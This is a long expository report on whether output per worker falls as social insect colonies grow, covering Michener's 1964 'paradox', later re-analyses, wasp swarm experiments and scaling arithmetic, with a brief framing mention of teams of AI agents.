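# Colony size and output per worker in social insects, and what it suggests about large teams of AI agents

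## Colony size, output per worker and how they are measured

Ants, honey bees, bumble bees and many wasps live in colonies, in which a few females breed and the rest mostly work. A paper wasp nest may hold two adults in spring, while a strong honey bee hive holds 60,000. Since the 1960s biologists have asked whether each member produces more, the same amount or less as a colony grows.

The question comes up wherever several units share a task. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (Hamann and Reina, 2020) applies it to processors, robots and the users of a system. Ideally, three times as many processors would compute three times as fast. But units that share a task have to coordinate, which can reduce the gain or even slow the whole system down. Some systems coordinate well enough to do better than the ideal. Since 2024, researchers have also tried adding members to teams of AI agents,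 which are language models that can act with software tools. Ants and AI agents have very little in common, but the arithmetic of group size is the same for both and is easy to get wrong.

### Who is in a colony, and when

A queen lays the eggs. Workers are females that seldom or never breed. They build the nest, fetch food and feed the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae). At some point the colony also raises reproductives, the males and future queens that leave to mate.

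A colony passes through a founding stage, when the nest begins; a growth stage, when it raises workers; and a reproductive stage, when it raises males and future queens. Di Pietro, Caliari Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, followed this cycle in a paper wasp, *Polistes gallicus*, near Barcelona. A female that has survived the winter starts the nest alone, and her first offspring stay as workers. About 70% of the way through a 97-day season, the nest switches rather abruptly to producing males and future queens. The colony is gone by the end of the season.

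In other species, several females may found a nest together, or a swarm of workers may leave with one or more queens and start a new nest with a full workforce. A swarm shrinks before it grows, because workers die before the new brood matures. It shrinks by about half in one tropical wasp and by up to 90% in honey bees, according to *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera*, a review of ants, bees and wasps by Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022). Honey-bee colonies also live for years, so a sample from a single week of early summer may mix new colonies, growing ones and ones already raising reproductives.

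### Output, input and efficiency

Jeanne and colleagues define *productivity* as what the colony produces (brood, reproductives, stored food and the nest itself), measured as a number, a mass or an amount of energy. They define *colony size* as the number or total mass of the colony's females. *Per-capita productivity* is productivity divided by the number of members who did the producing. *Ergonomic efficiency* is a stricter measure that compares all forms of output with all forms of input over a fixed time, ideally with both in units of energy.

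Almost nobody can measure all of that over a colony's whole life, so researchers count something easier as a proxy, usually the number of brood in the nest. Jeanne and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can mislead. Suppose each worker brings in enough food either to rear two young or to keep two adults alive. A growing colony of 50 workers then has 100 brood, or 2.0 per worker. A larger colony, already in its reproductive stage, has 200 workers, 350 brood and 50 adult males and future queens, who eat but do no work. It has only 1.75 brood per worker, although each worker brings in just as much food, because the count leaves out the adults they feed. If 25 of the future queens look like workers and the researcher counts them as such, the figure falls to about 1.55.

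Different proxies for output can give opposite answers in the same experiment. The bee researcher John Harbo set up honey-bee swarms of five sizes, from 2,300 to 35,000 bees. Brood per worker was highest in the swarms of 4,500 bees, while honey per worker was highest in the swarms of 17,000 and 35,000.

Jeanne and colleagues think that measuring the mass of brood per worker per day avoids most of these problems. Mass matters because an egg and a nearly grown pupa are equal in a plain count. Time matters because larger founding groups of some wasps rear their young faster, and a researcher who waits for every nest to reach the same stage misses that difference. Few studies measure output this way. A simpler measure can still be a decent proxy if somebody checks it. In *Predictors of nest growth*, Grinsted and Field (2018) checked one for the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* in southern Spain.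 They measured output as new nest cells per day. In 17 of their 65 nests they also scored the brood by its stage of development when the first workers matured, and the nests that had grown fastest had the highest scores.

### The scaling exponent

A compact way to relate output to size is a power law:

output = *a* × size^*b*

Here *a* is a constant and *b* is the scaling exponent. If *b* is 1, doubling the colony doubles its output, so output per member stays the same. If *b* is 0.8, doubling the colony multiplies its output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so output per member falls to 87% of its previous value. With the same exponent, a colony ten times the size produces 6.3 times as much, which is 63% as much per member, and one a hundred times the size produces 40 times as much, which is 40% as much per member.

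Exponents can also be above 1. The number of patents, for example, rises faster than human population, according to an article on leaf-cutting ants in The Conversation. The amount of honey stored may also rise faster than colony size. In older hive data that Jeanne and colleagues cite, colonies of 60,000 bees stored 1.54 times as much honey per bee as colonies of 15,000. That gives an exponent of about 1.3, which is a rough estimate because it uses only two colony sizes.

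To estimate *b*, researchers plot the logarithm of output against the logarithm of size, which turns the power law into a straight line with slope *b*. They then test whether the slope differs from 1. Di Pietro and colleagues ran this test on the 12 of their colonies that lived long enough to produce reproductives, and found no significant difference. That fits constant output per worker, but 12 colonies could easily be too few to detect a modest decline. Jeanne and colleagues warn that, across the whole literature, a result of "no effect" may only mean that the sample was small.

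### The average member and the next one

Output per worker is an average, and it can fall as a colony grows even if the marginal return, the amount one more worker adds, stays the same. If a nest produces 10 units plus 2 for every worker, five workers produce 20 units, or 4 each, and fifty produce 110, or 2.2 each. Output per worker almost halves, although each worker adds exactly 2. Jeanne and colleagues note that when researchers fit a straight line to total output in insect colonies, the line usually starts above zero. That alone makes output per worker fall as colonies grow, though often only slightly.

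If a colony's total output follows a power law with exponent *b*, the next member adds *b* times the current average output per member. At *b* = 0.8, a newcomer adds four-fifths as much as the average member produces. Both the average and the newcomer's contribution keep shrinking as the colony grows, but neither reaches zero.

In Grinsted and Field's wasps, which lived in groups of 2 to 12 females, the marginal return shrinks much faster than that. Their fitted model predicts that a third wasp increases the nest's growth by 0.11 cells a day, or 23%. It predicts that an eleventh adds only 0.0074 cells a day, less than 1%, and that a twelfth slows growth by 0.011 cells a day. From the same figures, a group of ten builds about 1.1 cells a day, or 0.11 per wasp, which is roughly fifteen times what the eleventh would add. A female choosing between joining a large group and starting her own nest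 is affected by how much she would add, so the marginal figure matters more to her than the average.

The predicted downturn at the end is less believable than the flattening before it. Only eight of the 65 nests had more than eight wasps, and the curve in the model came from a squared term that fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.098). A fitted curve of this kind has to turn down somewhere, even if the real relationship only flattens.

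### Three curves that look alike at first

Falling output per head is compatible with three very different futures for the group as a whole. Total output may keep growing for ever, only more slowly than the group does. It may level off at a ceiling. Or it may reach a peak and then decline, which engineers call retrograde scaling. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), a paper on dividing robots among tasks, models the retrograde case with a formula from computing, the Universal Scalability Law. For a group of *n* units, output relative to a single unit is

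*n* / (1 + α(*n* − 1) + β*n*(*n* − 1))

The α term stands for contention, or competition between units for something they share. The β term stands for the work of keeping units consistent with one another. It grows with the number of pairs, so it outweighs the other terms in a large group. If β is zero, output rises towards a limit of 1/α. If β is above zero, output peaks at a group size of √((1 − α)/β) and then falls.

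The table compares a power law with this formula, with invented values. One member working alone produces 1 unit in every column.

| Members | Keeps growing (*b* = 0.8) | Levels off (α = 0.05, β = 0) | Peaks and declines (α = 0.05, β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 39.8 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 19.6 | 1.0 |

Output per head falls in every column. Colony output is saturated only if the total levels off, and worse than saturated only if the total declines. Under the power law, the next member of a colony of 1,000 still adds about a fifth of what a lone insect would make. Charles Michener reported in 1964 that output per female dropped as colonies grew, but total output rose in every species he examined, so the drop was not evidence of saturation.

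In the row for ten members, the three curves differ by less than the ordinary scatter among nests, but by 100 members they differ widely. Data from small groups are therefore a poor guide to which curve a larger group would follow.

Output per worker can level off while the colony's total output keeps growing. Harbo calculated the total gain in mass per bee, counting brood, stores and the food the bees had eaten. According to Jeanne and colleagues, this gain rose with swarm size up to 9,000 bees and then stayed constant up to 35,000, so over that range the colony's total grew in proportion to its size. Yet *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* (2026) cites Harbo for "diminishing returns" in the strongest colonies, because they gained little more per bee than medium-sized ones. That study's own hives are a better example of levelling off. In three of its four trials,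 the strongest quarter of the colonies all gained similar weight despite their differences in strength. The study leaves open whether colony size or something in the surroundings was the cause.

### Output, energy and survival

Size may change at least three things about a colony, and a gain in one does not prove a gain in another. The discussion so far has covered only one of them, output per worker.

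Energy use per gram of colony is another measure. If energy use rises with colony mass to a power below 1, larger colonies use less energy per gram. With an exponent of 0.8, for example, a colony of twice the mass uses 1.74 times the energy, or 87% as much per gram. Biologists call this hypometric scaling, and *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (2022) reports that social insect colonies often show it. Lower energy use doesn't necessarily mean more efficient work, because workers might use less energy by doing less, and then output per worker could fall too.

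A colony's expected output also depends on its chance of surviving. Suppose small nests produce 2.0 reproductives per founding female when they succeed, and half of them succeed, while large nests produce 1.5 and 90% succeed. The large nests are less efficient, but a female can expect 1.35 offspring in one against 1.0 in a small nest. Jeanne and colleagues keep efficiency and survival separate, and they exclude failed colonies from efficiency figures. They compare this to a study of weight gain in ageing people, which should not record those who die as weighing zero kilograms. But if inefficient small colonies die more often, excluding failures leaves a sample of unusually efficient small colonies, which makes large colonies look worse by comparison. It is also not safe to assume that bigger groups always survive better, since Grinsted and Field note that earlier studies of the Spanish paper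 wasps disagreed about this.

### Within a species and across species

All of this assumes a comparison between large and small colonies of the same species. Comparisons across species can mislead. Suppose workers of one species rear three young each, whether the colony has 10 members or 30. Workers of another rear one each, whether it has 1,000 or 3,000, because they put more of their effort into defending a big nest. A graph of all these colonies would show output per worker falling steeply with size, even though it stays constant within each species. Species differ in their timetables and in how they split effort between growth, upkeep and reproduction, so Jeanne and colleagues reject pooled data as a test of the effect of size.

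Following one colony as it grows has a similar flaw, because the colony also ages and changes stage. It is cleaner to compare colonies of one species, at the same stage and in the same season, that happen to differ in size. An experiment like Harbo's, in which the researcher decides how many bees each colony gets, is cleaner still. But an assembled colony may not work like one that grew to its size unaided, and Jeanne and colleagues excluded experiments whose conditions they judged too unnatural.

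## 1964: Michener reports falling output per female

In 1964 Charles Michener, a bee specialist at the University of Kansas, published "Reproductive efficiency in relation to colony size in hymenopterous societies". (Hymenoptera is the insect order that includes ants, bees and wasps.) He wanted to show that social insects behave in ways that make efficiency vary with colony size, and to explain how colonies and their worker caste evolved. Jeanne and colleagues credit him with the first review of how efficiency changes with colony size within species.

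### Brian's ants

Michael Brian had begun studying the question in ants in the 1950s. In a 1953 experiment, he gave groups of 5 to 320 workers of the red ant *Myrmica rubra* unlimited food and 50 larvae per group, to find the best ratio of larvae to workers. He recorded how many larvae were changing into adults after 17 days, how much weight the average larva gained in 11 days, and how many larvae were alive after 25 days. On all three measures, the largest groups achieved the least per worker. This was to be expected because the largest groups had the fewest larvae per worker, a problem that Michener, who used these results, acknowledged.

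Brian's 1956 experiments suited the question better, because larger groups also got more larvae. In one, groups of 3 to 160 workers had one larva per worker, and after ten days group size had not significantly affected larval growth. In the other, he compared one group of 30 workers and 190 larvae with the same totals divided into ten groups of 3 workers and 19 larvae. Over a week, the average larva gained 1.23 milligrams in the small groups, two-thirds more than the 0.74 milligrams gained in the large group.

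Brian thought this happened because workers in the big group tended to pile up the larvae and then could not reach many of them. He suspected that his artificial nests had encouraged the piling, since the low ceiling of a natural brood chamber leaves no room for it.

### What Michener counted

Michener used counts of nests, both his own and other people's. The table follows the list that Jeanne and colleagues compiled. Its total matches his 18 species if the eleven included the two *Polybia* wasps that he also analysed separately.

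| Insects | Who gathered the data | Sample size | What Michener used as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four species of sweat bee | Michener and co-workers, mostly at Curitiba in Brazil | 9 to 109 per species | Cells holding eggs, small larvae or pollen |
| A bumble bee, *Bombus pensylvanicus* | Webb, 1961 | 24 | Workers, males and future queens raised over the season |
| Honey bee | Farrar, 1931, in Massachusetts | About 66 in May, 51 in summer | Sealed brood cells |
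| Eleven species of swarm-founding wasp | Richards and Richards, 1951, in Guyana | 49 | Cells holding eggs |
| Red ant, *Myrmica rubra* | Brian, 1950 and 1953 | 12 colonies, and 7 to 9 laboratory groups | Number, weight or survival of larvae |

For most species, somebody had collected whole nests, which destroyed them, and counted the adult females and brood inside. Michener plotted the brood against the number of females, with one point per nest, and then plotted the brood per female against the number of females.

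He called the second figure *reproductive efficiency*, meaning the ability of a colony's females, both queens and workers, to produce the next generation's reproductives. It is what this report calls per-capita productivity, with brood as the proxy for output. For the wasps he counted only eggs because they were recent. The females that had produced them were probably still in the nest when the collectors took it, while some that had fed the older brood might already have died.

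### Why brood could stand for reproductives

Michener was interested in males and future queens, but hardly anyone had counted them, and a nest can't produce any more once it has been collected. He argued that a colony's ability to raise workers was "positively correlated with its ability to produce sexual forms", so the brood in a nest was a fair index of reproductive success, whatever it would have become. Bouwma, Nordheim and Jeanne (2006) call this assumption reasonable in *Per-capita productivity in a social wasp*, although their results went against Michener's conclusion.

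Michener's evidence for the correlation was Morgan Webb's work on bumble bees. Webb housed colonies in the field and marked every worker and reproductive as it emerged, which gave a nearly complete record of what each colony produced from its first workers onward.

Michener also required that the colonies be at the same stage of development and differ only in size, so that season and age would not confuse the result. According to Bouwma and colleagues, he tried to meet this condition by using colonies collected in the same season. He knew that mixing species was risky, but he pooled the wasps because he had too few nests of most species to analyse each separately. Jeanne and colleagues, who re-examined all his data in 2022, accept that he was open about these weaknesses but think he drew too firm a conclusion.

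### The result and its proposed causes

Total output rose with colony size in all 18 species, but output per female fell in 16 of them. Output per female showed no trend in a Brazilian sweat bee, *Ruizantheda divaricata*, in a sample of only nine nests, and output per worker rose in Webb's bumble bee.

The bumble bee was the only species in the set for which somebody had counted the reproductives. Jeanne and colleagues later fitted a line to Webb's figures. On that line, a colony that raises 50 workers over the season produces about 0.47 males and future queens per worker, and a colony that raises 100 produces about 1.04. Doubling the workers therefore more than quadruples the reproductives. Michener was right that colonies with more workers produce more reproductives. But brood per female can stand in for reproductives per female only if reproductives rise roughly in proportion to workers,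 and in these bees they rose much faster.

Michener concluded from the 16 declines that there were "social patterns causing higher efficiency per female the smaller the group". He thought workers in a large group might get in one another's way, or might undo or duplicate one another's work. Brian's piles of larvae would be an example of workers getting in the way. Michener also concluded from the pooled wasp data that productivity per female had fallen as species with larger colonies evolved.

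Counts of brood and females don't show whether interference or something else caused the decline. Output per female would also fall if members of large groups did less work, or if the queen could not lay fast enough to keep all her workers busy. Grinsted and Field wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet explained how the decline comes about. They saw no sign of laziness in newcomers to their paper wasp nests, who seemed to work harder than the subordinates already there. There was better evidence that the residents reduced their effort, since wasps of a given rank usually work less in larger groups. Either interference or reduced effort would give Michener's curve, but the same amount of work would produce less only if there was interference.

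### The paradox

If output per female really does fall as colonies grow, and each female does best alone or in a small group, then the existence of large colonies needs explaining, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring.

Under the power law from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.8 and a lone female producing 1 unit, a hundred females in a single colony produce about 40 units. In ten colonies of ten they would produce 63, and nesting alone they would produce 100. Selection should therefore break up large colonies. Yet sweat bees live in groups of fewer than a dozen, honey bees in tens of thousands, fire ants in hundreds of thousands, and some army ants and at least one swarm-founding wasp in millions, according to Bouwma and colleagues.

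The puzzle takes two forms, depending on what the females can do. A paper wasp in spring can mate, lay eggs and start her own nest, so the puzzle is why she would ever join another female's. She may add much less to that nest than its average output per female, so the average understates how hard her joining is to explain.

In some ants the workers have no ovaries and so have no such choice, and the question applies to the colony as a whole. Colonies that stopped growing sooner, or divided sooner, should have produced more reproductives with the same number of workers, and over many generations the typical colony should have shrunk.

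Kinship only partly resolves the puzzle. Also in 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the theory of kin selection, which holds that a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives that carry copies of it. A worker can pass on genes this way by rearing her mother's young. But how many she passes on depends on how many extra young her help produces, and if Michener was right, a worker in a large colony adds few.

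Michener's data leave out nests that failed, because they came only from colonies that were alive when someone collected them or counted their brood. He suggested that large colonies defend themselves better and keep conditions in the nest steadier. If such advantages make up for the decline in output per female, the decline is not a paradox.

### From a finding to a rule

The finding soon went into the standard books. Edward O. Wilson called it the "reproductivity effect" in *The Insect Societies* (1971), and Michener called it a rule in *The Social Behavior of the Bees* (1974). In *Sociobiology* (1975), Wilson listed it as an "anti-social factor", one that works against the evolution of social life.

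In 1990 Bert Hölldobler and Wilson repeated Michener's finding in *The Ants*, for many years the main reference work on the subject. Their chapter on the origin of workers, reproduced on AntWiki as *The Ants Chapter 4*, credits Michener with the discovery and says the effect "appears to occur generally in the social insects", citing Wilson's own 1971 book. They also used the finding against Michener's 1958 proposal that cooperation evolves when a group can reproduce better than a single individual. Larger colonies produce more in total, they wrote, but less per member, so the advantage of living in a group has to come from somewhere else, and they looked for it in survival.

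The phrase "Michener's paradox" appears in a 1991 paper by John Wenzel and John Pickering, 27 years after Michener's 1964 paper. Neither Jeanne and colleagues nor Bouwma and colleagues cite an earlier use. In their 1995 textbook *Social Evolution in Ants*, Andrew Bourke and Nigel Franks described the decline as a general feature of insect colonies. In 1998 István Karsai and Wenzel wrote of a "per-capita paradox".

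Biologists repeated the claim partly because new data kept seeming to confirm it. Clouse (2001), in *Some Effects of Group Size on the Output of Beginning Nests*, lists more than a dozen works, from Brian's in 1953 to one on fire ants in 1993, and reports that females in larger groups "almost always" had fewer offspring each. Clouse called these results a serious problem for theories of social evolution, since they contradicted the reasonable expectation that animals become more efficient by working together. However, many such studies compared nests begun by one female with nests begun by several. They are useful for understanding why a wasp starts a nest alone or with others in spring, but provide little evidence about a hive of 60,000 bees.

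Jeanne and colleagues found 295 works that cite the 1964 paper and judged that most people who cited it did so uncritically. A few researchers reported exceptions in the insects they knew best. Nobody reviewed the whole question until 2022.

By then the name had also changed its meaning. Wenzel and Pickering's phrase suggests a puzzle, but later authors often use it for the pattern in the data. Kramer, Scharf and Foitzik (2014), in *The role of per-capita productivity in the evolution of small colony sizes*, write that productivity per head often declines in larger colonies and that this pattern is "known as Michener's paradox". Grinsted and Field use the term in the same way. The difference matters because the pattern isn't always puzzling. If brood per female falls only because the count leaves out other kinds of output, we would not expect selection to make colonies smaller.

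## 1971 to 2006: explanations for large colonies, and wasps that did not fit

Biologists who accepted Michener's finding that output per female falls as colonies grow looked for a benefit of size that could outweigh the decline. They mainly proposed that larger colonies might survive more often and have a steadier food supply. Meanwhile Robert Jeanne of the University of Wisconsin was studying *Polybia occidentalis*, a tropical American wasp that founds its nests in swarms. His results gave him reason to doubt that output per female fell at all in swarm-founding wasps.

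### Survival

Better survival can make up for lower efficiency, as in the earlier example of small and large nests. In the invented figures below, output per female falls with colony size as expected from a scaling exponent of 0.8, while the chance of survival rises.

| Females in the colony | Output per female if the colony survives | Chance of surviving | Expected output per female |
|---|---|---|---|
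| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 60% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 90% | 0.36 |

A female in a colony of ten has nearly twice the expected output of a lone female, although her colony produces less per female if it survives. Growing from ten to a hundred brings no further benefit, because survival rises by only half, not quite enough to offset the fall in output per female.

The argument has a limit, because no colony can survive more than 100% of the time. Once most colonies of a given size survive, better survival can't make up for much more inefficiency. With the same exponent, a colony a hundred times larger than another has to survive 2.5 times as often to make up for its lower output per worker, which is impossible if more than 40% of the smaller colonies survive.

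Michener had already suggested that larger colonies have better defence and steadier conditions in the nest. Jeanne and colleagues note that numbers alone might provide both, even if the colony puts no more effort per head into defence, and that a larger colony is less likely to lose all its adults by chance. Suppose each founder has an even chance of dying before the first workers emerge, and the deaths are independent. A lone founder then dies half the time, while four founders all die one time in 16 and ten all die about one time in 1,000. Protection against chance deaths could explain why a few females nest together, but hardly why a colony has 60,000 members and not 6,000. Defence or temperature control could explain that difference only if it kept improving with colony size.

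Jeanne and colleagues cite field studies of several insects in which smaller colonies survived less often, and they regard the survival benefit of larger colonies as well documented in species with small colonies. But better survival in large colonies is not evidence that their members produce less, because it would favour large colonies just as much if output per female were constant.

### Pooling food evens out luck

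John Wenzel and John Pickering, whose 1991 paper used the phrase "Michener's paradox", proposed a different benefit. A forager may come home with a large catch one day and nothing the next. If many foragers share what they bring in, the good and bad days partly cancel out, and the brood gets a steadier supply of food.

Suppose each forager's daily catch averages 2 units, with a standard deviation of 2, and varies independently of the others'. In a group of *n* foragers, the catch per head still averages 2, but its standard deviation is 2/√*n*. The table uses a normal approximation to give the chance that the catch per head falls below 1 on a given day. The approximation is crude for a lone forager because it allows negative catches. The last column is for foragers whose catches have a pairwise correlation of 0.25.

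| Foragers sharing food | Standard deviation, independent luck | Chance of less than 1 per head, independent luck | Chance of less than 1 per head, correlated luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 16% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2% | 18% |

A steady supply can be worth some loss of efficiency. Larvae may starve on a bad day, and a colony that stores no food can't save the surplus from a good one. If crowding cut the average catch per head in the group of 16 from 2 units to 1.6, the group would fall below 1 unit per head on about 12% of days, which is still far less often than a lone forager would.

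However, pooling makes very good days rarer, as well as very bad ones. If the brood needed 3 units per head, a lone forager would bring in enough on 31% of days and the group of 16 on only 2%. A steady supply therefore favours groups only where an average catch is enough to feed the brood.

The benefit also depends heavily on foragers succeeding or failing independently of one another. Foragers from one nest search the same neighbourhood in the same weather, and prey often occurs in clumps. If the correlation between foragers' success is only 0.25, most of the benefit disappears, and even a very large group would fall short on 16% of days.

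*Evolution of sociality by natural selection on variances in reproductive fitness* (2007) tested Wenzel and Pickering's argument in a social bee. As the argument predicts, total brood weight varied less among colonies with more females. This is only weak evidence that bees live in groups because of the steadier supply, since averaging would reduce the variation whether or not natural selection had favoured lower variation.

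Brood counts may also mislead because the result can depend on when they are made. Early in the season, small colonies of the same bees had more brood per female than large ones, which matches Michener's decline, but the difference had gone a few weeks later, by early summer. The paper suggests that some small colonies start more brood than they may be able to feed, so that no food goes to waste if foraging goes well.

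### Shorter waits in larger colonies

Survival and steady food can explain large colonies even if their members work less efficiently. Jeanne's work on *Polybia* wasps challenged the premise that members of large colonies are less efficient. Some of these wasps fetch wood pulp, some fetch water, and others build with the pulp. Biologists call this task partitioning, and it means that one wasp often has to hand material to another.

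In 1986 Jeanne published measurements of the labour newly founded colonies needed to repair their nests. According to Bouwma and colleagues, large colonies completed a fixed amount of repair in fewer worker-minutes than small ones. A worker-minute is one wasp working for one minute, so ten wasps working for six minutes use 60. Large colonies therefore used less total labour for the same repair, in addition to finishing sooner by sending more wasps.

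One reason was that wasps in large colonies spent less time waiting for each other. *Task partitioning in insect societies* (Anderson and Ratnieks, 1999) reports Jeanne's timings. In colonies of more than 350 workers, a wasp returning with pulp took an average of 6.7 seconds to find a builder and unload, compared with 16.1 seconds in colonies of fewer than 50. Pulp foragers in small colonies often handed over only part of a load and built with the rest themselves, which suggests that they had difficulty finding partners.

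Anderson and Ratnieks built a computer simulation to see why colony size should matter. Foragers fetch loads and hand them to receivers, who put them away and return for more. Each trip takes about 500 units of time, with some random variation, and each handover takes about 50. Whoever arrives first has to wait for a partner. The random variation causes this waiting, because if every trip took exactly the same time, foragers and receivers would arrive together whatever the colony's size. When there is only one forager and one receiver, either one sits idle if the other is late, but with 500 of each, another partner soon turns up.

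In a colony of 10 workers, the average wait was 2.3% of the length of a trip. It fell to 1.25% with 100 workers, 0.42% with 1,000 and 0.15% with 10,000. When Anderson and Ratnieks raised the variability of trips to a level comparable with field data on honey bees, the wait was 7.4% of a trip in a colony of 10 and 0.9% in a colony of 1,000.

This mechanism can raise output per worker as colonies grow, but the gain is small and soon levels off. In the more variable case, when the trip, the handover and the wait are all counted, a worker in the colony of 1,000 handles about 6% more loads than one in the colony of 10. Eliminating the remaining wait would add less than 1%. Real wasps might gain more if their waits are long compared with their trips.

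A colony also needs the right ratio of foragers to receivers. In the simulation, even a small excess of either made the average wait much longer. Large colonies were sensitive to this because a queue builds up faster when more workers arrive. When Anderson and Ratnieks lengthened foraging trips by 2% without changing the numbers of foragers and receivers, the average wait rose by 0.7 units in a colony of 10 and by 3.0 units in a colony of 1,000. The wait was still shorter in the larger colony, but by much less than before.

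Wasps seem able to correct such imbalances. In a later experiment, Jeanne gave builders extra pulp. Pulp foragers then had to wait longer to unload, and they foraged less. Builders also refused their loads, and the foragers responded to the number of refusals as well as to the wait.

If workers in small groups lose a lot of time waiting, small colonies should avoid handovers, and some do. In the ant *Ectatomma ruidum*, hunters in colonies of fewer than 16 workers carry their own prey home. In colonies of 21 or more, some ants sting the prey and others carry it. Honey bees hand nectar to receivers inside the hive, while bumble bees, whose colonies usually have a few hundred workers, store it themselves. Anderson and Ratnieks note that dominance among nestmates also affects who hands food to whom, so waiting time may not be the whole explanation.

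### Making every colony start again

Colonies that save labour on repairs may not use it to raise more brood. To find out whether they did, Jeanne and the statistician Erik Nordheim had to account for colony stage, which had made Michener's wasp data so hard to interpret. Michener had used nests from a single season, but that did not solve the problem because tropical colonies at every stage exist at the same time.

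Swarm-founding wasps offer a way round this. If a researcher takes their nest apart, the adult females leave together and build a new one nearby. The colony is then back at the founding stage, whatever its age, and its size is the size of the swarm. Jeanne and Nordheim (1996), in *Productivity in a social wasp*, measured what newly founded *Polybia occidentalis* colonies had produced after 25 days. An egg takes longer than that to become an adult, so every adult in the nest was a founder, and the founders had produced all the cells and brood.

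Jeanne and Nordheim counted the cells and weighed the dried brood. On both measures, output per wasp rose with swarm size. The best-fitting curve for total output had a positive squared term. If total output were 2*n* + 0.01*n*², for example, where *n* is the number of adults, each wasp in a swarm of 100 would produce 3 units and each wasp in a swarm of 300 would produce 5.

Jeanne and Nordheim suggested that shorter waits were the cause. But the simulation shows that the savings from shorter waits are limited, while a curve of this kind keeps rising indefinitely, so the curve can describe output only over the range of sizes in the experiment.

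The largest colony in each of the two years raised unusually little brood. Jeanne and Nordheim offered three explanations, but two colonies were too few to decide between them. Output per wasp might peak at a medium colony size and then fall. These colonies might have had too few egg-layers, since they had the lowest proportions of queens. Or they might have been mature colonies that put less of their effort into brood.

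The evidence for a rise also rested largely on two very large colonies, as Bouwma and colleagues, including Jeanne and Nordheim, acknowledged in 2006. Without those colonies, colony size had no significant effect on output per wasp. This result is much weaker than the claim in the 1996 paper's title, but it still does not support the decline Michener described.

Jeanne and Nordheim suspected that Michener had found a decline in swarm-founding wasps only because he combined different species and colony stages. His measure, eggs per female, would make the problem worse. Jeanne and colleagues later used a simple model of one colony to explain why. After a swarm settles, queens keep laying while founders die, so the number of eggs per female rises. It peaks just before the first new workers emerge, when the colony is smallest, then falls as workers emerge and the colony grows. A sample of nests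 at different stages would therefore contain small colonies with many eggs per female and large ones with few, even if every wasp worked equally well throughout.

### A dispute about scatter

Karsai and Wenzel (1998), in *Productivity, individual-level and colony-level flexibility, and organization of work*, instead treated colony size as a possible cause of how a colony works, and compared how different wasp societies build their nests. They wrote that large colonies commonly have smaller workers and lower output per head, but perform more complex tasks as a group.

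The argument helps explain some differences between species. Bouwma and colleagues agree that species with larger colonies tend to have more specialised workers and more complex communication. But comparing species can't show how size affects colonies of the same species.

Karsai and Wenzel also reinterpreted the *Polybia* results. When Jeanne and Nordheim plotted cells per wasp against colony size, small colonies varied more than large ones, so the points formed a funnel. The weight of nest material per wasp showed the same pattern. Wenzel and Pickering had predicted a funnel for food intake, because luck averages out in large groups. According to Bouwma and colleagues, Karsai and Wenzel took the funnel as agreement with Michener.

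Bouwma and colleagues replied that this confused the spread of the values with their average. Suppose three small colonies produce 1, 2 and 6 cells per wasp, and three large colonies produce 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The upper edge of the graph slopes downwards because the most productive colony is small, but the least productive colony is also small, and both groups average 3. Michener's decline requires a higher *average* in small colonies, which Jeanne and Nordheim had not found.

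Bouwma and colleagues were right about this. They also accepted that steadier foraging in large groups might well explain the funnel. The *Polybia* data therefore supported Wenzel and Pickering's argument about luck, but only partly, because brood weight per wasp did not form a funnel. The data did not support the decline that steadier foraging was meant to offset.

### New colonies, and a flatter result

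The reply used new data from a wasp of another genus, *Parachartergus fraternus*. The National Science Foundation had funded a project to explain how workers in large colonies each produce more, a pattern described in the grant's summary as a recent discovery. Under that grant, Bouwma and colleagues repeated the 25-day experiment in Costa Rica in 1996 and 1997.

They took nests apart, marked some of the wasps with paint to distinguish the swarms, and followed each swarm to its new site. On the 25th evening they collected each nest after dark, when nearly all the foragers were home, and picked up any stragglers the next morning. This avoided a flaw in the older wasp data that Michener used. Those collectors had often taken nests by day and missed some of the adults, which makes output per head look too high, especially in small colonies.

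The 35 colonies ranged from 27 to 735 adults. The table sorts the published figures into three size classes and gives simple averages, with the range for cells in brackets. The brood figures leave out two colonies that built cells but had only two or three eggs in them.

| Adults on day 25 | Colonies | Cells per adult | Dry brood per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–149 | 10 | 2.7 (1.2–5.3) | 7.5 mg |
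| 165–269 | 13 | 2.3 (1.1–3.8) | 17.0 mg |
| 323–735 | 12 | 3.0 (2.2–4.1) | 17.3 mg |

Bouwma and colleagues found no significant effect of colony size on either measure. Small colonies again varied more in the number of cells per adult but did not build more on average.

A simple fit of the logarithm of total cells against the logarithm of colony size, ignoring year and date, gives an exponent of about 1.03, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.19. At the lower end, a colony ten times the size would build about a quarter fewer cells per wasp, and at the upper end, about 50% more. The data are therefore evidence against a decline in cells per wasp as steep as an exponent of 0.8 would give, but they don't rule out a mild one.

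The brood weights look less even. The ten colonies of fewer than 150 wasps raised less than half as much brood per adult as the rest. Part of the gap is because seven of the ten came from 1996, a poor year, but the smallest colonies had the lowest average in both years. Because small colonies varied so much, Bouwma and colleagues weighted each colony in the formal test by the square of its size, so the largest counted about 740 times as much as the smallest. This is a reasonable way to handle uneven scatter, but it makes the test weak evidence about very small swarms. If these did differ from the others, the raw averages suggest that they produced less brood per wasp, the opposite of Michener's pattern.

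Year made a larger difference than colony size. The average colony raised about 8 mg of brood per adult in 1996 and 20 mg in 1997. Bouwma and colleagues suspected that rain had reduced output in 1996. They had collected that year's colonies late in the wet season, which included three week-long spells of heavy daytime rain, and these wasps stay in the nest during showers. In 1997, colonies collected later in the sampling period also produced less. Researchers who happened to collect small colonies in good weeks and large ones in bad weeks could therefore find a steep decline in output per adult with colony size where none existed.

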